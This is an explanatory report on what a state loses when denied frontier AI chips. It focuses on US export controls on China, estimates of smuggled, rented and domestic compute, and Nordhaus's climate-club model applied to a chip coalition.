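# What it costs a state to lose access to frontier AI chips

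## What is denied, and when a penalty makes joining pay

The most capable AI models run on a few kinds of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, with the stated aim of slowing Chinese progress in AI and its military uses. A coalition of states that set rules for advanced AI could use similar restrictions to encourage other states to join, by giving members access to the best chips and denying it to non-members. Whether this persuaded a state to join would depend on what it would lose without the chips and what it would give up by accepting the rules. Most attempts to measure the loss concern China, the only major AI power already subject to such restrictions.

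### Chips, memory and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small pieces that run at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia designed its chips for this work. In 2017 Nvidia added units called tensor cores, which multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Later generations handle larger tables and numbers stored in fewer bits.

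Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. Training feeds enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts billions of stored values until its output improves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. Both require fast arithmetic, but speed is often limited by memory or by the links between chips. During inference, a chip must fetch those billions of values from memory and does only a few calculations with each, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Designers therefore put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. In training, tens of thousands of chips may work on one model in lockstep and must keep exchanging their adjustments, so slow links between them can delay the whole job.

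The newsletter ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips read from memory at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip. Eight Blackwell chips working together can read 64 terabytes a second from their own memories but exchange only 14.4 with one another. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

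Because chips differ so much, a bare count of them means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI computing, defines it this way:

*H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)*

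Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the major laboratories now use them widely for training and inference. It calls the unit an imperfect proxy because the unit is based on chips' specifications rather than their performance in use.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents by their 8-bit arithmetic speed probably understates both China's capacity to run models and the American lead in the newest hardware. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. Chinese buyers took roughly 1.5 million of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts these to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100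 for inference. Nvidia's newest products can also do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, which an 8-bit count leaves out.

ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each have computing power equal to 2 million H100s. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest kind that are tightly linked in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are new, and those are spread over several sites. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of frontier models. This conclusion rests on engineering reasoning rather than measurement, but *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also holds that national totals matter less than whether one laboratory can gather enough chips. CSIS expects Beijing to pool chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, whereas ChinaTalk thinks vigorous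 competition among Chinese companies makes pooling difficult.

### US controls on chips for China, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, has changed its definition of a forbidden chip several times. Its first rule, of October 2022, covered only chips that met two thresholds: links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second, and a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. (Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.) According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia barely changed the processing performance of its A100 and H100, cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. An H800 still counted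 as one full H100-equivalent.

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports the Bureau's own conclusion that, after that first attempt, China could still buy chips that allowed training very close to the cutting edge. The October 2023 rule was therefore based on total processing performance and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a total processing performance of 2,368. According to Epoch AI, the H20 could be sold without a licence until April 2025, when Washington began to require one. In August 2025 the government approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

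According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent fee. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It also capped shipments of any such product to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Permission does not guarantee sales, and Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted a claim that China was "rejecting" the chip.

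| Period | Strongest Nvidia chip China could lawfully buy | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 0.32 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 1.0 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 |
| From January 2026 | H200, case by case | 1.0 |

In the first year of controls, China got a chip with three times the arithmetic speed of the one it had been buying. Only the 2023 rule sharply reduced the performance of the chips China could buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best Nvidia chip in the United States, the B300, had 23.6 times the performance of the best exportable one before the H200 decision and 3.54 times after it. Because a buyer can partly make up for weak chips by purchasing more of them, the paper also compares performance per dollar, where the ratio fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

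For a few months the United States also had something closer to a chip club on paper. Under a January 2025 rule, 18 close partners had free access, a large middle group had capped access, and a third group, including China and Russia, would normally get nothing. The rule grouped states by their relations with Washington rather than by whether they accepted rules for AI, and the Trump administration rescinded it.

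None of these rules reduced China's supply to zero. A restricted state can still buy chips that remain legal, smuggle banned ones, rent chips in data centres abroad through remote access, or make its own. Company accounts give a fair idea of legal purchases, but estimates of smuggling span a wide range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. ChinaTalk considers remote access even more uncertain, because controls on it were weak or absent and easy to get round at the time of its count. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has also restricted since 2024, limits Huawei's chip production in the near term.

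### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate economics has a worked-out model of an agreement that punishes outsiders. A state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost itself while most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each state does best by letting the others act. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a way out. Members of his club keep their domestic price of carbon at or above an agreed target, and they levy a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Each state then compares its position inside with its position outside, and joins if

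*P > C*

Here *C*, the cost of joining, is what the state gives up by accepting the rules, minus any benefit it gets from them. In the climate case, this is the extra cost of cutting emissions minus the climate damage the state avoids through its own participation. *P*, the penalty, is what the state loses by being excluded, compared with what it would have had as a member.

Nordhaus considers whether the United States would join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a target of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Without tariffs, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year from climate policy by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining, so *C* is $8.2 billion and it stays out. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it collects tariffs from countries that remain outside. *P* is the difference,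 $52.3 billion, so joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

He then tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent brought in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5 percent to get more than nine-tenths of the possible benefit. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, the highest he tried. China joined in 63 percent of the combinations that included a tariff.

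The pattern at $100 matters for clubs on any subject. A large country acting alone might choose a carbon price of a tenth of the global target. Joining would then raise its price from $2.50 to $25 under the mild target and from $10 to $100 under the strict one, and the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. The harm from the tariff doesn't depend on the target, so *C* grows while *P* stays the same. A penalty large enough to secure agreement to mild rules may therefore be far too small for strict ones. The penalty also shrinks if few states join, because a small club can tax only a small part of an outsider's trade.

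Unlike this tariff, a chip embargo costs the members that impose it money. In the American example, $36.7 billion of the $52.3 billion is gain to the member, and the rest is harm to the outsider. Nordhaus stresses that a modest tariff benefits those who levy it, while most sanctions hurt both sides. A chip embargo hurts both sides because the members' companies lose sales. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal. The fees on the H20 and H200 make the policy somewhat more like a tariff. Members might still accept the loss to keep their lead over the outsider, but that motive may not be equally strong in all of them.

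Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate does not hold for China, which has imposed export controls on materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States dropped licence requirements for chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. Nordhaus also assumes that governments pursue national economic welfare as they perceive it, and he remarks that their estimates may be wrong but still form the basis of negotiation. For chips, too, the excluded government's decision depends on its own estimate of *P*.

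### Why a missing chip is harder to price than a tariff

Nordhaus could quantify his penalty because trade continues under a tariff. Customs offices record that trade, and economists have estimates of how national income responds. In his model, an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods lowers China's income by 0.018 percent. An embargo leaves no such record because the blocked sales never happen.

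The analyst therefore has to estimate what the state would have had if it had joined. Past purchases are a poor guide, because China last had free access before October 2022, largely before demand for AI chips surged. The embargo does not account for all of China's efforts to make its own chips, because Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014. The loss also depends on the club's terms. An outsider would lose a great deal if members could buy without limit, but only the ration if the club rationed chips, as the January 2026 rule would ration H200s.

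Substitutes bring the figure down further, because the state loses only the value the withheld chips would have added over the next best option, whether that is weaker chips, smuggled ones, rented ones, domestic ones, or cleverer programming. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and organised the work around their slow links. Every substitute has drawbacks. Smuggled chips, for instance, come without Nvidia's servicing, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

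Because chips last for years, a cut-off does its damage slowly at first. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* reports that developers have kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. Analysts disagree about what happens later. CSIS expects the loss to grow, because a patchwork of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips may be enough for today's largest training runs but not for runs that need millions of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to the long record of export controls that failed to stop the spread of technology, such as Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, and to the incentive that every embargo gives its target to build a replacement. A government that cares mostly about the next few years will underrate the penalty if CSIS is right, while a patient government may decide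 to wait out the cut-off if the historical pattern holds.

Because of these difficulties, researchers have measured different things and called them all loss. Missing compute is the computing power a state would otherwise have, measured in H100-equivalents. The price premium is the extra amount buyers in the excluded state pay for a restricted chip. The capability lag is the number of months by which the state's best models trail the world's best. Lost income is measured in money or as a share of national output, while lost military and political power has no agreed unit.

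Even with a common unit, adding these up would count the same harm several times. A chip shortage first reduces the state's compute and raises the price of the chips it can still get. Having less compute delays its models, the delay reduces its income from AI, and the lower income pays for a smaller army. Of these, a government wants only income and power for their own sake, so only they belong in *P*, and they overlap to the extent that power depends on wealth. A state's income need not fall when a rival grows richer, but power is relative, so a state can lose power to a rival with better models even if its own have improved.

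## How much compute China has and lacks

Estimates of how much compute China lacks depend on how much it can use now. That amount is uncertain because smugglers do not report their sales and cloud companies do not disclose which of their customers are Chinese. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none gave a figure.

### ChinaTalk's two counts

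In April 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's compute by different methods and compared results only after both had finished. One added up the chips Chinese companies get through every route.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
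| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for lawful imports, of which H20s make up nearly half, is the most certain of these. The figure for Chinese-made chips, most of them Huawei's, is based on reported shipments and advertised speeds, so it is too high if the chips perform worse than advertised.

The analyst used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate smuggling and remote access. These give each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, draw from the ranges many thousands of times and show how the totals spread out. The results depend heavily on the ranges. The central estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the analyst took into account news of a single case, in which executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, allegedly plotted to sell China $2.6 billion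 worth of Nvidia chips.

The remote-access estimate starts from reports of data centres that Chinese companies use abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The biggest unknown is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. The analyst then scaled up the total to allow for unreported arrangements.

ChinaTalk's other analyst estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. This second count adds up the inference required for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, which would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. The analyst assumed that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number needed to about 431,000.

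For training, the starting point was the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. The analyst added half again for likely under-reporting and then scaled up to all of China's laboratories, which gave about 298 million chip-hours a year. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent use, that takes about 128,000 H100s. Inference and training together need about 558,000. The last step allows for chips that are in transit, in clusters still starting up, or in reserve. The analyst assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment:

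*558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million*

The second count's match with the first is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second count depends heavily on the assumed share of chips that work. If 10 percent work, the count is 5.6 million, and if 30 percent work, it is 1.9 million. The analyst based the 20 percent figure on conversations and the range other people commonly propose. Any share between about 12 and 31 percent would have put the second count within the first one's range.

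The calculation may also allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. On average, only about 270,000 are in use. If those are 20 percent of the total, China has roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, half the published figure. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and it claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. The second count is more useful as a lower bound. If its workload estimate is about right, China cannot have much less than half a million H100-equivalents.

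A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration puts the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs about 1.98 petaflops on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit.

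The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China, which excludes remote access, but the match may be a coincidence. A total for compute installed in China would omit chips rented abroad, and it is unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips or chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on.

### Smuggled chips and the detection rate

Epoch AI's model, also from April 2026, estimates chip smuggling into China using both the diversion of chips from lawful supply chains and their sale to buyers in China.

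To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for almost nine-tenths of that. The model reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides it by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that comes to light.

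Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a central value of about 25 percent, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its range is 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60 percent.

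The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that gets reported, can account for nearly all of that range. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the median implies that roughly 130,000 of the reported H100-equivalents actually arrived. The total would be about 1.3 million if those were 10 percent of the traffic and about 170,000 if they were 80 percent. More indictments alone won't settle the detection rate, since they could mean either that smuggling has grown or that investigators are catching more of it.

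Epoch AI also makes an estimate from resale, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with its diversion estimate, which it weights more heavily, to reach a final estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

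This range easily includes ChinaTalk's 452,000, but both estimates draw on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which had estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the think tank's method. An error in the think tank's guess about how many chips a typical seller handles would therefore affect both estimates.

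The evidence on Megaspeed has also changed since April. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If both companies are right, about two-fifths of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's database did not happen. Epoch AI did allow that none of Megaspeed's chips might have gone to China. But two people told the news site The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. It is unclear how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases.

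Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, concludes that this pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro rate of 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion, that amount would represent about 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, or a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, also traces chips through Southeast Asia and through university purchases, but this evidence is more about routes than volumes.

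SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, gives a much higher estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) states that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping there. That mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026.

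The Supermicro case gives a rough way to convert gigawatts into chips. By Grunewald's account, those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts. If the mix of chips was similar, 1.5 gigawatts would run at most about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, possibly more than Epoch AI's upper bound. Some of the difference is because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026 alone. If most of that was AI servers at Supermicro prices, about 600,000 H100-equivalents entered China in 2026, almost as many as Epoch AI's central estimate for the previous two years combined. Outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the 1.5-gigawatt total, because SemiAnalysis sells the full data behind that total to subscribers.

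### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Remote access is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates it at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining buyers reduces the figure to about 9 million. The lower limit is the amount that news reports and company statements show Chinese firms renting.

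China could reach the upper limit only by renting almost every chip on the market, so the limit is a poor estimate of how much China actually rents. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could easily be somewhat higher, because the reports leave out deals that nobody noticed. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million allows for some of these.

Rented chips are worth less to China if it cannot train models on them. Network delays between China and foreign data centres probably don't rule out large-scale training, though ChinaTalk argues that they probably do. In training, the heavy traffic runs between chips inside the data centre, while the link to China only has to carry data, instructions and the finished model. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article made much the same point and suggested that China's rules on sending user data abroad are a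 bigger obstacle. People in the data-centre industry told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies train abroad and run inference at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian compute). If that is common, losing remote access would hurt the training of new models more than rented chips' share of China's total compute suggests.

Until a rule took effect on 19 November 2026, such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on physical exports.

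Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two new licence requirements. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The second requirement doesn't apply to recipients headquartered in America if the exporter reports the transaction. If regulators set the threshold for "significant" too high, a Chinese company might avoid the first requirement by spreading its work over many small contracts.

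On ChinaTalk's central figures, remote access makes up 36 percent of the compute available to China. With King's lower limit for remote access and the same stock of chips inside China, the share is 27 percent. Grunewald reckons that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. The licences for the five countries should also make smuggling harder, but they cannot recover chips already in China, so they would affect the future supply of smuggled chips more than the present stock.

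The rule requires licences rather than banning the trade, so Washington can still decide how much compute China loses. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia soon told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They also note that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Congress has been considering a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act. Its effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), would depend on its scope, how well the government could enforce it, and when a cloud service counts as an export.

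### Why the ratios range from 6 to 49

Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute differ by a factor of eight. Much of the difference comes from what each one compares, as ChinaTalk's numbers show. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. On the crude assumption that the United States controls everything China does not, the compute gap is about 14 to 1 if only lawful imports and domestic chips count as Chinese. Adding smuggled chips brings it down to 10 to 1, and adding rented ones as well brings it to 6 to 1.

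*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay arguing that the United States could slow its AI development without losing its advantage, gives a figure of 9 to 1, which falls within this range. King compares only the compute each country owns and puts China's projected holdings for 2026 at less than 5 percent of America's, a gap of more than 20 to 1.

The ratio can be even higher for chips added in a single year. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without American exports to China, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 in one scenario and 21 to 49 times as much in another. The gap in total stock is narrower because China still has about 217,000 H100-equivalents of A100s, A800s and H800s bought before the October 2023 rule, as well as all its H20s, none of which count as new supply. If yearly additions stayed at 31 to 1, the gap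 in stock would gradually widen towards that ratio as old chips wore out.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how policy would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200s. This doubles the ratio in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, the ratio is 17:1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5:1 if it grows fast. In a more permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies, and the ratio falls from a peak of 7:1 in 2027 to either 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030.

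| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's count, set against the world total | Stock, including smuggled and rented chips | about 6 to 1 |
| Parrack | Compute advantage, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| King | Compute owned, projected for 2026 | more than 20 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, without exports | 21–49 to 1, or 31 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Installed in the US against available to China, 2027, strict controls | 12 to 1 |

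For a state deciding whether to join a coalition, access to chips matters more than ownership, because a rented chip can train a model just as an owned one can. But the relevant figure is how much compute the state could still get after the coalition had closed every route it could. The present gap of around 6 to 1 reflects controls that leave many routes open. Rhodium Group's figure of 12 to 1 is a better guide to strict exclusion, though it assumes stronger enforcement than Washington has ever achieved.

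### How many chips China would have bought

Even with free access to chips, China might have bought fewer than American companies did, so even a well-measured gap with the United States would not equal China's loss. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts and America's at 56, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. This gap is much smaller than the gap in chips, which suggests that China could have housed and powered many more AI chips than it has. The evidence is weak, however, because both totals include data centres that do ordinary computing, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

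The decision to allow H200 sales partly tested what China would buy. One scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, involved three million H200s. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so they would have more than doubled the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

The same analyst had earlier forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. One campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Texas will hold more than 300,000. The analyst expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60 percent of China's total, Huawei about 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad the rest. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or H200, so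 the forecast implied nearly half a million H200s, about twelve times as many as arrived.

Beijing caused much of the shortfall. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. The government had let several big internet companies take roughly 10,000 each. Beijing also restricted H20 sales after Washington allowed them to resume in 2025.

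It is hard to say whether chips that Beijing turns away should count toward the penalty for losing access. A government that refuses 600,000 H200s it could have apparently values extra compute less than the ratios suggest, or cares more about building its own industry. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as giving up American chips to drive self-reliance. But Washington has repeatedly changed which chips it will sell, and China might refuse them mainly because it expects another cut-off. In that case, membership of a coalition that guaranteed supply could be worth far more to China than the H200 licences were, provided Beijing believed the guarantee.

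## How far Chinese-made chips fall short

How much China loses without foreign chips depends on how well its own can replace them. Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Smaller makers include Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025 (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). The most detailed comparison is Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's plans, which compares Huawei with Nvidia. It leaves out the smaller Chinese makers and other American ones, such as Google.

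### Weaker chips and fewer of them

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about one petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic, roughly half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the 950 at 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits (13.5 petaflops against 2).

Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip in that total counts as 0.59 H100-equivalents and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9, so the two disadvantages multiply:

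*(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26*

Huawei produces about 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia 23 million. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Huawei's annual output is still large by Chinese standards, nearly equal to the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted for all the Chinese-made chips in use or in stock in April 2026.

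These figures are based on advertised speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall further behind in use. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has 76 percent of the H100's advertised speed at 16 bits. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it delivered about 60 percent of the H100's speed.

Blablová and Rahman also found that Chinese chips had been catching up. At 16 bits, the best Western chip was more than ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast in mid-2025. The trend has since reversed, partly because Nvidia's chips have improved most at 4 and 8 bits and partly because the 950 has less arithmetic power than its predecessor, the 910C.

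### Manufacturing, memory and software

Huawei's processors come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

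Huawei could compensate with bigger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, the share of working dies of any area is

*0.7^(area ÷ 137)*

The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies. About 18 percent of the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each, would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's, which measure about 400. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer (the disc of silicon from which dies are cut), so each wafer would yield more than three times as many working dies. Huawei seems to have accepted a slower chip so that SMIC could make it in quantity.

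Huawei had less need to do so earlier, because TSMC made many of the dies for its previous chips. It obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit at present. South Korean and American companies make almost all of the world's advanced HBM, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had seen the restriction coming. Patel and colleagues estimate that they collected 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the rule and its enforcement. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output that year shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

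| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but suit different stages of inference. A model first reads the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It then writes its answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, for the reading stage. The 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, is for writing answers and training. Selling two versions lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

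Software widens the gap further. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is more than fifteen years old, and most AI developers know it well. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. Software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

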